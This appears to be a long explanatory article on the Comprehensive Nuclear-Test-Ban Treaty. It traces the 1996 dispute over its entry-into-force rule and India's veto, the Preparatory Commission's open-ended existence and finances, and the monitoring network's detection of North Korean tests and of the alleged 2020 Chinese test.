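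The memo remains unconfirmed. It is reportedly classified, and Johnson heard the story from one person. Berdennikov recalled hearing "something" about such a memo but had not seen it and seemed to doubt that it was genuine. Ramaker knew nothing about it. Even if the memo is genuine, it might have been a fallback plan in case the talks failed, which would make it weaker evidence of what Russia would have accepted in Geneva.

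Britain's case rested on Weston's argument that Pakistan would sign if it could be sure the treaty would not bind it before it bound India. He expected that India, left alone outside the treaty, would find its isolation intolerable and eventually join. Years later he told Johnson that Pakistan had specifically promised Britain that it would join if the rule required India's accession.

The rule assured Pakistan that the treaty would not enter into force without India. Johnson (1996), in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, thought it certain that Pakistan would stay out if India did, and saw this as an important reason for Pakistan's insistence on all eight states. But the rule also meant that Pakistan had little to lose by waiting, and the British theory depended on Pakistan signing before India.

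George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, circulated a memo in early June predicting that requiring India's ratification would turn the treaty into a "hot-button political issue" there, contrary to what Britain expected. He thought India was unlikely to sign soon and called a rule that depended on it "self defeating". He advised leaving India's leaders room to sign later, perhaps with further inducements. The foundation he worked for funded many of the groups campaigning for the treaty, but his argument rested on Indian politics. The Hindu nationalist BJP had just held power for 12 days, and according to later reports its prime minister had immediately authorized nuclear tests, though the government fell before they were carried out.

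Some diplomats suspected that Britain had another motive. A German diplomat called the rule "Britain's Revenge" on the United States, whose testing moratorium had ended British tests in Nevada. Ledogar confirms that Britain had wanted three more tests for its Trident warhead, and Weston confirmed to Johnson that the Ministry of Defence, rather than the Foreign Office, was behind the refusal to compromise. Neither point proves revenge. The minister David Davis told Parliament in June that the ban had to include every nuclear-capable state not otherwise barred from testing, and the ministry may simply have believed this official argument.

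The United States and, by 1996, France preferred a looser rule but did little to obtain one. The United States gave priority to inspections, and even tried to bargain with entry into force to win concessions on inspections from China and Russia.

### A second chance after five years

At the Conference's meeting on 20 June, India and Iran warned that the talks had lost sight of disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador, said India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form. She also rejected any wording that would affect India's sovereign right to decide whether to join.

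That day Ramaker offered a new formula, which worked in stages:

1. The treaty would enter into force once all the states hosting the listed monitoring facilities had ratified, as in his May draft.
2. If this had not happened within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, and the treaty would take effect automatically 180 days later.
3. Any state that had ratified could stop the automatic start by asking for a conference. The ratifying states could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority.
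4. A ratifying state that disagreed could defer its own membership until the original list was complete or until it changed its mind.

Unlike earlier waivers, this one would let the treaty start without the full list unless states acted to stop it. The fourth step was for Pakistan and Egypt, neither of which wanted to be bound before its rival. It also resolved the difficulty with Austria's proposal, because no state that had ratified would be bound against its will.

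India, Israel, Japan and the United States expressed interest in the formula, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected it outright. Britain objected that the treaty could enter into force after five years without the threshold states. Johnson thinks a simpler version might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in his May draft. The formula came too late, and it still began with the list of host states, which India was about to leave.

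### The last three days

On the evening of 26 June, delegates met to discuss entry into force. Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican ambassador coordinating the issue, argued for a list combined with a waiver. Weston then reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony and would not be bullied. Weston also told Germany and Japan, which opposed the strict rule, that their role was only to pay for the treaty. Japan warned that it would not fund the Preparatory Commission if entry into force were unreasonably delayed.

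Johnson was waiting outside the room, and her account relies on diplomats who were inside. They told her the exchange ended any chance of a useful discussion. Weston's remark about the hook was reportedly in his written statement, but he improvised the one about payment and later regretted it.

De Icaza then asked each delegation whether it could accept the rule in the May draft. The delegates seem to have thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India said it could not accept the rule, although several others said they would have preferred something more flexible. Most of the governments wanted a looser rule, but the poll made the strict one look acceptable to everyone except India.

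On 28 June a group including former Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to the White House and obtained a promise that President Clinton would seek a more flexible rule. Clinton raised the issue with the British prime minister, John Major, at the G7 summit in Lyon. Weston was then told by phone to be more flexible, but it was too late to change the text.

Ramaker presented his revised treaty on 28 June and declared the negotiations over. Several delegations had wanted the treaty to list the members of the newly enlarged Conference and include a waiver. The United States thought 60 states too many, and Britain, China and Russia still refused any waiver. Ramaker therefore kept only the Conference members that also appeared in the IAEA's reactor tables, which left 44. In case some of them did not ratify, he revived a Canadian idea for a political conference.

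Both camps then asked for limits on that conference. Supporters of the strict rule wanted it on record that the conference could not waive any of the required ratifications. India wanted an assurance that the conference could not impose sanctions, and Ramaker gave one. Because the conference would have neither power, some delegates called it a "handwringing conference". The Acronym Institute account suggests that it might still be able to agree on provisional application.

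### India's veto and the vote in New York

The Clinton administration disliked the rule but feared that further bargaining would unravel the treaty. On 26 July the president promised to support Ramaker's text "without change". An American speaker repeated those words in Geneva, according to the Conference on Disarmament record. Berdennikov warned that if others reopened the text, Russia would seek changes too.

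The United States then reopened the text for China, which wanted inspections to be harder to approve, and agreed to require 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council. Ramaker included the change in his final text of 14 August. On 8 August, Ghose had proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough for entry into force, apparently dropping India's demand that it wait for a disarmament timetable. Nobody took up her proposal. Indian newspapers concluded that the text could change for a recognized nuclear power but not for India.

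In a speech on 20 August, Ghose accused a few countries of coercion. According to the United Nations (1996) summary, she said they had got the rule changed after India rejected the May draft, in order to impose obligations on India. She called it unprecedented to deny a sovereign country its voluntary consent to a treaty. Three years later, the Indian magazine Frontline (1999) still described the rule as the product of "backroom manoeuvres" to force the threshold states into the treaty.

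The charge was legally weak because the list did not oblige India to sign. Australia's ambassador, Richard Starr, said it was inaccurate to call the rule illegal or coercive. India had a better political case, because it had removed itself from the May list by withdrawing its stations, and two days later Ramaker replaced that list with one India could not leave.

RFE/RL (1996) reported from Geneva that Ledogar called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. India may well have wanted to keep that option, but this alone does not explain the veto, since India could have stayed outside the treaty and let others adopt it. Acronym Institute's *1996* records that Ghose had indicated in June that India would not block consensus unless a binding condition coerced it. The Strategist's contributor also writes that India had said it would let others adopt the treaty,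 and that it vetoed the text because of the entry-into-force rule. But India's refusal to sign came before the list of 44 and had other causes.

India vetoed the text in the negotiating committee in August. With Iran's support, it then stopped the Conference from sending the UN even a procedural report with no treaty attached. The text was instead, as Ledogar put it, "sort of bootlegged from Geneva to New York". On 22 August, moments before the final meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador asked during a speech of thanks for the draft to be issued as an official document. The Conference's president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Hours later, Australia asked for a meeting of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

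India at first submitted amendments in the General Assembly, including one to Article XIV. But 127 states, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, had joined Australia in sponsoring the treaty, and the amendments went no further. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, and that with Article XIV in the text "this Treaty will never enter into force". The next day she and India's UN ambassador told reporters that India still wanted a comprehensive treaty and would keep pressing for nuclear disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996).

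Pakistan voted in favour, but its ambassador, Munir Akram, had said before the vote that it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed. According to Johnson, this meant until India signed. Outside the hall, Weston told Johnson that he was very disappointed.

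## How a preparatory body became a standing organization

When the signatories created the Preparatory Commission in November 1996, they expected the treaty to enter into force within a few years, according to a 2016 legal study of the Commission by Bauer and O'Reilly, two Commission staff members writing in a personal capacity. They cite Weston, the former British ambassador, who wrote in 2012 that he had assumed all five recognized nuclear-weapon states would ratify and then encourage others to follow. Much of the founding text makes sense only given that expectation.

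### The founding text

The signatories adopted a short resolution with an annexed text of 22 paragraphs. No government had to ratify it, and the Commission opened its first session the next day. Bauer and O'Reilly describe the Commission as legally separate from the future CTBTO, so the treaty's missing ratifications do not affect the Commission's existence.

Each member state has one representative in the Commission. According to NTI, non-signatories that host monitoring stations, or are due to, may attend technical meetings about the network as observers but take no part in decisions. Pakistan has observer status. Paragraph 8 also reserves secretariat jobs for nationals of signatory states, which rules out Indians, Pakistanis and North Koreans.

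The Commission has widely used its power under paragraph 7 to conclude agreements. CTBTO's *Legal Resources* lists cooperation agreements with the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO and several others. The Commission also negotiates with the 89 states that host monitoring facilities, because it needs exemption from their taxes and customs duties to send and maintain equipment. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 50 of these states have signed an agreement or arrangement, and 42 of the 50 are in force. The other 39 states have not signed one after nearly thirty years.

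Much of the founding text lists the documents needed for the CTBTO's opening. Paragraphs 9 to 12 call for a draft agenda, draft rules of procedure, a staffing plan, and a work programme and budget for the organization's first year.

Paragraph 13 requires the Commission to make all the preparations needed for the verification system to work when the treaty enters into force, and to report on the system's readiness to the first Conference of the States Parties. Under paragraph 14, the Commission supervises the development and testing of the monitoring network and the data centre, and their "provisional operation as necessary" until the CTBTO formally commissions them. Nobody knows when the treaty will enter into force, so the duty to prepare has become a duty to keep a worldwide network in working order at all times. The drafters anticipated some of this, since paragraph 5 lets the Commission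 spend its members' money on running costs as well as construction.

The Commission's political role has also grown. Under paragraph 18, it was to "follow the ratification process" and give legal and technical advice to signatories that asked for it. The annual report for 2025 describes promoting signature and ratification as one of the Commission's two main activities. Advice on request suited governments that already meant to ratify, but it was unlikely to persuade the others.

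Under paragraph 6, the Commission should decide by consensus, but unlike the Conference on Disarmament, it can vote when consensus fails. The chairman must first postpone the vote for 24 hours and keep looking for agreement. A simple majority of the members present and voting decides questions of procedure, and a two-thirds majority decides questions of substance. If all 188 members voted, 126 could carry a decision of substance. The six holdouts that belong to the Commission could not block it by voting together, though any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force.

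When the CTBTO takes over from the Commission under paragraph 20, a state party's payments to the Commission "shall be deducted in an appropriate way" from its contributions to the CTBTO's regular budget, under Article II of the treaty. This would have been simple after two or three years of start-up costs. After thirty years, the accumulated payments far exceed any annual budget, and deducting them in full would leave the new organization with little income from its founding members for a long time. The wording "in an appropriate way" presumably allows the parties to agree on a smaller deduction.

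### An ending with no date

Under paragraph 21, the Commission ends when the first session of the Conference of the States Parties closes. If the treaty had entered into force on the earliest possible date, the Commission might have ended in autumn 1998, when it was about two years old.

The Preparatory Commission's early decisions suited a body that was expected to be short-lived. According to CTBTO's *Report of the First Session of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), it adopted provisional rules of procedure, provisional financial regulations and provisional staff regulations. It appointed its first executive secretary, the German diplomat Wolfgang Hoffmann, "initially for 24 months", until 2 March 1999, a few months after the earliest date the treaty could have entered into force.

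The Commission's first session broke off on 22 November 1996 without agreement on a budget, structure or staff, Johnson (1996) reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*. The official report attributes the suspension to a lack of time. Delegates settled all three matters when they met again in Geneva in March, and Hoffmann was "clearly relieved", according to Johnson (1997) in *CTBT Moves to Vienna*. The secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997.

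The founding text does not require a scheduled review or a vote on whether to continue, and it has no procedure for dissolving the Commission or leaving it. Membership depends on signing the treaty, so Russia remained a member when it revoked its ratification in 2023. A government that wanted to leave would presumably have to renounce its signature.

The Commission therefore continues by default. Paragraph 5 requires the signatories to meet its costs every year, with no final year.

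The signatories could probably close the Commission, since they created it by a resolution that another resolution could presumably amend or repeal. In practice, they control it through the budget, because a government that loses patience can press for cuts or withhold its contribution. Carlson argues that the resolution, two decades of funding and the specific measures agreed by the members show that they intended to bind themselves legally to the preparations. If he is right, a member could not lawfully stop paying just because it was tired of waiting. But the only penalty for not paying in the resolution's text is the loss of a vote.

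### Agreements with Austria and the United Nations

In August 1994, during the first year of the talks, Austria offered to host the future organization. The offer, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 4 August 1994 from the Permanent Representative of Austria* (1994), covered all the organization's organs, including a data centre, and mentioned a possible preparatory commission. Paragraph 3 of the founding text later placed the Commission at the CTBTO's future seat so that staff and equipment would not have to move.

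The Commission adopted a host agreement on 20 November 1996, the first day of its first session. Austria's parliament approved it, and the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published it in October 1997 as *Abkommen zwischen der Republik Österreich und der Vorbereitenden Kommission* (1997). The English text, CTBTO's *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2025), gives the Commission the use of land, buildings and facilities in the Vienna International Centre, which also houses the IAEA. The agreement covers only the Commission's seat, so the CTBTO will need a separate host agreement, which the Commission is responsible for drafting.

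According to CTBTO, the Commission is not part of the United Nations but follows the UN's common system for employing staff. On 26 May 2000, Hoffmann and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, signed an agreement on how the two organizations would work together. It needed approval only from the Commission, which had already given it, and from the General Assembly, which approved it on 15 June. The agreement entered into force the same day.

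The text, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship* (2000), recognizes the Commission as "an entity in working relationship with the United Nations". Each organization may propose agenda items to the other and attend many of the other's meetings without a vote. Commission officials may travel on a UN laissez-passer, which works much like a passport. NTI compares the Commission's position in UN meetings with that of the IAEA and the World Trade Organization, both of which are permanent. None of the agreement's 17 articles sets an expiry date or provides for the CTBTO to replace the Commission.

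### Budgets and unpaid dues

Carlson gives the Commission's budget for 2018 as $132 million. The budget for 2025 was $139.3 million, and the members approved the same total for 2026. The 2026 budget consists of $80.6 million and €58.7 million, which the Commission adds as if a euro were worth a dollar. The cost in dollars is therefore higher than the official total whenever the euro is worth more than a dollar. If the 2018 figure used the same method, the budget has grown by about 5.5 per cent in eight years, well below inflation.

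The signatories share the cost according to the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on the size of each country's economy. The Commission adjusts the scale because its membership differs slightly from the UN's. Some states also make voluntary contributions; thirteen did in 2025, including the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

By the end of 2025, the Commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of its 187 members at the time had paid in full. Under paragraph 5, a member loses its vote if it has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request for payment, so many of the other 83 may have kept their votes for the time being. The Commission can also let a member vote if it is satisfied that circumstances outside the member's control prevented payment.

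A state that loses its vote is still a member, and the loss matters less in a body that tries to decide by consensus. On paper, though, the rule is stricter than the one in the UN Charter, under which a state loses its General Assembly vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

The Commission also has to pay to replace worn-out equipment, a cost its founders had little reason to plan for. Some stations have reached the end of their design lives, although the treaty has not yet entered into force. The secretariat postponed the expense by running major equipment for longer than planned, but according to the annual report, running equipment past its useful life is "not viable". In 2025, the Commission spent $158 million, including $23.5 million from a capital investment fund and $11.9 million from multi-year funds.

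Some of this upkeep depends on voluntary funding from the Commission's members, who gave up $12.4 million of its $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023, mostly to maintain the monitoring system. The European Union, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, shared the concern of the Commission's Advisory Group that frozen budgets for 2026 and 2027 would affect this work. The Commission cannot leave such repairs to a successor because it cannot count on having one.

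### A permanent staff on temporary contracts

The secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, 13 more than a year earlier. They come from about 93 countries, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. About two-thirds work on verification, and the rest work in administration, law, external relations and similar areas. The secretariat also has internal auditors, a mentoring programme for women early in scientific careers, and a website in six languages.

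A recent CTBTO vacancy notice says that staff are hired on fixed-term appointments and can stay for a maximum of seven years. The notice presents the limit as a way to rotate staff and pass on knowledge, and it emphasizes succession planning. If the limit had applied since the Commission was founded, the entire staff would have been replaced at least four times. This suits an organization that might have to hand over to another at short notice, but it is an awkward way to run a technical network for decades, because the people who know a station or a piece of software best have to leave and others have to learn it again.

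The Commission's first three executive secretaries each served about eight years, although Hoffmann, the first, was initially appointed for only 24 months. NTI lists his successors as Tibor Tóth of Hungary (2005–2013), Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso (2013–2021) and then Floyd, an Australian. Tóth had chaired the Commission's working group on budgets and administration when it first met in 1997. The members have given Floyd a second term that runs through 2029, according to New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*. If he completes it, he too will have served about eight years.

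The members approve budgets for two years at a time and meet in regular sessions. CTBTO's *Schedule of Sessions* lists the sixty-seventh for 25 to 27 November 2026. The two working groups they set up in March 1997, one for administration and one for verification, still do most of the preparation for these sessions.

### Other bodies that prepared for an organization

Governments often create a preparatory commission when they agree to found an international organization. Derhami (2025) explains in *An Analysis of the Preparatory Commission in International Law* that someone has to do the practical work between the adoption of the organization's statute and the day it formally comes into existence. Most commissions do not last long enough for their legal status to need attention, and Derhami notes that it has received little.

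The table compares the test-ban Commission with three others.

| Body | Years | What it was waiting for | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory commission for the chemical weapons organization | 1993–1997 | 65 ratifications, from any states | The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force |
| Preparatory commission for the seabed authority | 1983–1994 | 60 ratifications, from any states | The Law of the Sea Convention entered into force |
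| Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization | 1948–1995 | Enough acceptances of the organization's charter | Governments founded the World Trade Organization instead |
| Preparatory Commission for the CTBTO | 1996– | Ratification by 44 named states | Still operating |

The chemical weapons commission was the nearest model for the test-ban negotiators. Signatories created it by a resolution in Paris in January 1993, and it too was to last until the first conference of the states parties closed. Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified when Hungary did. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia in November 1997, after the commission had handed over to the new organization in The Hague.

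The seabed commission took longer because the United States and other industrial countries objected to the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on deep-sea mining. Like the test-ban Commission, it did more than prepare, registering "pioneer investors", the governments and companies that had already spent money exploring the seabed, and reserving areas for them. Even so, the International Seabed Authority replaced it in the ordinary way when the convention entered into force in November 1994, a year after Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification. Most of the states that had ratified by then were developing countries. Governments negotiated changes to the mining rules before the convention took effect, and many industrial countries then joined.

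Neither of these commissions had a fixed end date, so the test-ban signatories followed normal practice in tying the end of theirs to an event. This carries little risk when a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, because if one state refuses, another can replace it. It became a problem for the test ban only because the treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, and no other state can make up for a refusal by one of them.

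The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization (ITO) comes closest to the test-ban Commission in age. Governments created it in Havana in March 1948 to prepare for the ITO, which would regulate world trade. The US Congress never approved the ITO's charter, and at the end of 1950 the Truman administration stopped asking it to. By then, governments had provisionally brought into effect a separate tariff agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), while they waited for the ITO. GATT had no secretariat of its own, so the Interim Commission's staff served as one.

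The arrangement lasted 47 years. The Interim Commission's staff served a working agreement throughout, because GATT's members applied its rules among themselves as law. The CTBT's signatories have not done this with their treaty. The arrangement ended because governments negotiated a different treaty, which created the World Trade Organization in 1995, and the staff moved there. The ITO never came into existence. The test-ban Commission would have to continue until 2043 to last as long as the ITO's Interim Commission did.

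## What the provisional organization can and cannot do

While the treaty is not in force, the Commission's staff can detect an explosion and tell the signatories about it, but they cannot demand an explanation from a government or send inspectors to the site.

### Treaty powers and present powers

The CTBT provides four ways to check compliance: the monitoring network and its data centre, consultation and clarification, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures. Consultation and clarification allows one state to ask another to explain a suspicious event. Confidence-building measures include voluntary notice of large chemical explosions that the network might mistake for nuclear ones.

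The table compares the main powers under the treaty with those the Commission has now. It follows Articles II, IV and V of the treaty and a similar comparison in Carlson's 2019 paper for the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, but uses newer station numbers.

| Power | With the treaty in force | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stations | 321 stations and 16 laboratories; parties must supply the data | 293 stations and 14 laboratories certified; hosts supply data with no treaty duty in force |
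| Data centre | Sends data and analysis to all parties, which may use them to verify compliance | Sends data and analysis to signatories, in provisional operation |
| Consultation and clarification | A party must answer another party's request within 48 hours | Draft procedures only; governments can ask through ordinary diplomacy, but nobody has to answer |
| On-site inspection | Any party may request one, and the suspected party must accept it if the Executive Council approves | Exercises only |
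| Executive Council | 51 elected parties, which decide on inspections | Does not exist |
| Conference of the States Parties | All parties; elects the Council and decides on measures against violators | Does not exist; the signatories meet as the Commission, which only directs preparations |
| Findings and sanctions | The Conference may suspend a party's rights, recommend collective measures and refer the case to the UN | None; individual governments may go to the UN Security Council |

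The provisional organization cannot punish violators, and the treaty's entry into force would add little power to do so. Even then, the Conference could only recommend collective measures such as sanctions. Binding measures would still require the Security Council's approval, and each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

### Which stations are missing

The monitoring network had 307 certified facilities at the end of 2025 and the same number in July 2026. A station is certified once it meets the Commission's technical specifications, so the total excludes some existing stations that are not yet certified. CTBTO's annual report lists the status of each facility type at the end of 2025.

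| Station type | Planned | Certified | Built but not certified | Under construction or contract negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

Some of the 28 gaps have political causes. Four are stations that India withdrew in 1996. In 2019 Carlson also listed Egypt, Pakistan and Libya as countries where planned stations did not yet exist.

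Other sites are hard to reach or supply. According to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, the network grew quickly after its first certifications in 2000, but the remaining facilities posed the hardest logistical and political problems. The network reached 300 certified facilities in 2019 and added only seven in the next six years. At that pace, the last 30 would take about 25 more years.

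Some work on the stations continues. CTBTO headlines included an agreement with Côte d'Ivoire on its stations in March 2026 and an American infrasound station in Antarctica in April. The number of certified stations was unchanged in July, which suggests that the Antarctic station had not yet been certified.

A more serious weakness is in detecting radioactive gases. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion, but a large chemical explosion produces waves similar to those from a nuclear one. Radioactive xenon leaking from the ground can show that the explosion was nuclear. The treaty calls for 40 xenon-detecting systems at radionuclide stations, and by the end of 2025 the Commission had installed 32 and certified 26. Only five of the 16 laboratories were certified to analyze xenon.

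### How provisional operation works

Stations send their measurements to Vienna over a closed network of satellite and land links. Software at the data centre compares signals from different stations to estimate the time, location and size of an event. The centre also uses weather data to help analysts work out where radioactive particles and gases came from.

The centre then sends the signatories both the measurements and its analysis, about 14 terabytes a year, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). A signatory does not have to ratify the treaty to receive them, so the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel are entitled to the same data as the states that have ratified.

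The data centre does not decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty's protocol leaves that judgment to the states parties, so this would not change after entry into force. The secretariat's job is to give every government the same evidence, including those with no monitoring equipment of their own.

A stricter limit applies until the treaty enters into force. In 2013 the Commission's legal staff wrote that signatories may not use the network's information for verification before then. Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues (2013), in *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections*, traced this rule to a working group report that the Commission adopted in 2002. In practice the rule restricts the organization more than its members, since a government that receives the data can hardly avoid drawing conclusions from them.

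### The dispute over data before entry into force

The Commission's founding text permits provisional operation only "as necessary", and signatories have disagreed about how much is necessary. On a narrow reading, stations should send enough data to test the equipment and train the analysts. On a broad reading, the network should run almost as it would under the treaty, because only continuous operation shows whether it is reliable. The rule adopted in 2002 works as a compromise because it allows stations to send data but bars the data's intended legal use.

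Practice has moved a long way towards the broad reading. Strictly speaking, the treaty was not being provisionally applied in 2008, because the signatories had never agreed to apply it as law. But a study that year by the International Group on Global Security, quoted by Tabassi and colleagues, suggested that a substantial part of it was arguably "already provisionally applied". The study acknowledged that formal verification and inspections had to wait until the treaty entered into force.

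Even so, the system did not run at full strength. In a 2019 VCDNP paper, Carlson suggested that interested states could pay for the data centre to operate around the clock.

Some of the expected data also fail to arrive. In 2024 certified infrasound stations delivered about 98 per cent of the data expected of them, and primary seismic stations about 88 per cent. Auxiliary seismic stations, which send data when the centre requests them, had the lowest rate, about 84 per cent. Their host states must pay to run and maintain them, while the Commission's regular budget covers only the cost of authenticating and transmitting the data. That probably explains part of the difference, though hydroacoustic stations did almost as badly. There are only 11 hydroacoustic stations, so one broken station lowers their average by nine percentage points.

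Host states can also interrupt the flow of data. In August 2019 a fatal explosion occurred at Nyonoksa, a Russian naval test range, which Russia attributed to work on an isotope power source. Seismic and infrasound stations recorded the explosion. Within days, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data, starting with the two nearest, at Dubna and Kirov. Russian operators reported technical faults, and a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending such data was voluntary. Chinese stations, the first of which was certified in December 2016, also had interruptions in 2019.

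Both countries later resumed transmission. If the treaty were in force, withholding data would breach a legal duty, and other parties could demand an explanation. At present, the secretariat can only ask the host country for the data.

Russia's conduct since 2023 has been more reassuring. In December 2023, soon after revoking its ratification, it finished the last of its 32 facilities. Floyd told Chernenko in November 2026 that Russia still operates them and sends their data to Vienna. One possible reason is that even a government that rejects the treaty wants to know what its rivals are doing.

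### North Korea's six tests

North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The network detected all six, according to CTBTO (2026).

The 2006 explosion had a yield of about 700 tonnes, below the 1,000 tonnes the network was designed to detect, but around 20 stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up xenon that analysts traced to the test. In 2009, 61 seismic stations recorded a larger explosion, but no station found radioactive gas, for reasons that remain unclear.

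By 2013 the network was much denser, and 96 stations recorded North Korea's test that year. Signatories received the first automatic estimates of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it. Stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive evidence of the test about eight weeks later. North Korea claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb in January 2016, but the network's data did not fit that claim. More than 100 stations recorded the 2017 test, the largest of North Korea's six.

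After each test, the secretariat could analyse the data, brief the signatories and issue a statement. The Security Council condemned the tests and imposed sanctions, using its own powers under the UN Charter. When governments feared another test in June 2022, Floyd appealed to North Korea to renew its 2018 commitment to stop testing, according to CTBTO (2022). He also assured the signatories that the system was ready to detect "any nuclear test", although detection of very small tests could not be guaranteed.

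Inspectors would have added little in these cases, because North Korea announced its tests and nobody needed an inspection to confirm them. A looser entry-into-force rule would not have opened the test site either, because a treaty that took effect without North Korea would not have required it to admit inspectors.

### The allegations against China and Russia

The American allegations of 2025 and 2026 concern much smaller explosions, and the powers the organization lacks matter more for these. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of nuclear testing but gave no date or place for the network's analysts to check. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, said at the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

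*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

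NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. It quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. The station, PS23, belongs to the Commission's own network, as Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes.

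Floyd then said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Both were far below the network's 500-tonne threshold, so the data alone could not show their cause with confidence.

The two statements are compatible, because a station can record a signal too weak to classify. But the first was easy to read as clearing China, and anyone who read only that statement would not have learned that the network had recorded anything.

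Independent analysis was also inconclusive. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves as rock slips sideways. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found relatively strong compressional waves. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and had been recorded at only one station, so a natural event remained possible.

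DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report, which Liang summarizes, decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt but only 20 to 40 in rock. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a 500-tonne explosion there might look like one of 12.5 to 25 tonnes, well below the network's worldwide threshold.

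The threshold is lower at some former test sites because analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. Two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose 2020 report Liang cites, thought such comparisons might reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. Neither Floyd nor NORSAR reported such a match for June 2020. According to the Academy's report, the uncertain effect of decoupling would also be a serious difficulty for anyone trying to cheat.

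Small tests can still be worth the risk. The Academy's report found that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and low-yield designs, and that explosions of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help improve more advanced designs. Floyd told Chernenko that artificial intelligence already helps his analysts pick out weak signals and that he expects the network to become more sensitive.

The treaty has other tools for explosions too small for the network to identify, but the United States could not use them. Only states parties can request inspections or be required to accept them. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, and it could not have entered into force unless both did. The allegation against Russia would face the same legal obstacle, and it did not include a specific event like the one Yeaw described at Lop Nur.

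Governments have continued to work on compliance and detection outside the treaty. In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China amid doubts about its compliance. China has no treaty deadline for answering them. Five days later, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to study how to detect small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026).

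### How an inspection would work

With the treaty in force, Article IV would allow an inspection to begin within days:

1. A party sends a request to the Executive Council and the director-general. It may use data from the network, evidence from its own satellites and sensors, or both.
2. The director-general asks the suspected state for an explanation, which it has 72 hours to give.
3. The Council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour.
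4. The first inspectors arrive within six days of the request.

The treaty encourages states to seek clarification from each other first but does not require it.

The requirement for 30 votes, which China obtained late in the negotiations, makes an inspection hard to start. An abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection without openly opposing it. North America and Western Europe together have ten seats. In a case like that of June 2020, the United States would have needed at least 20 votes from other regions on the evidence of a weak signal from one station, and it might well have failed to get them. Equivalent inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are much easier to start because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop them.

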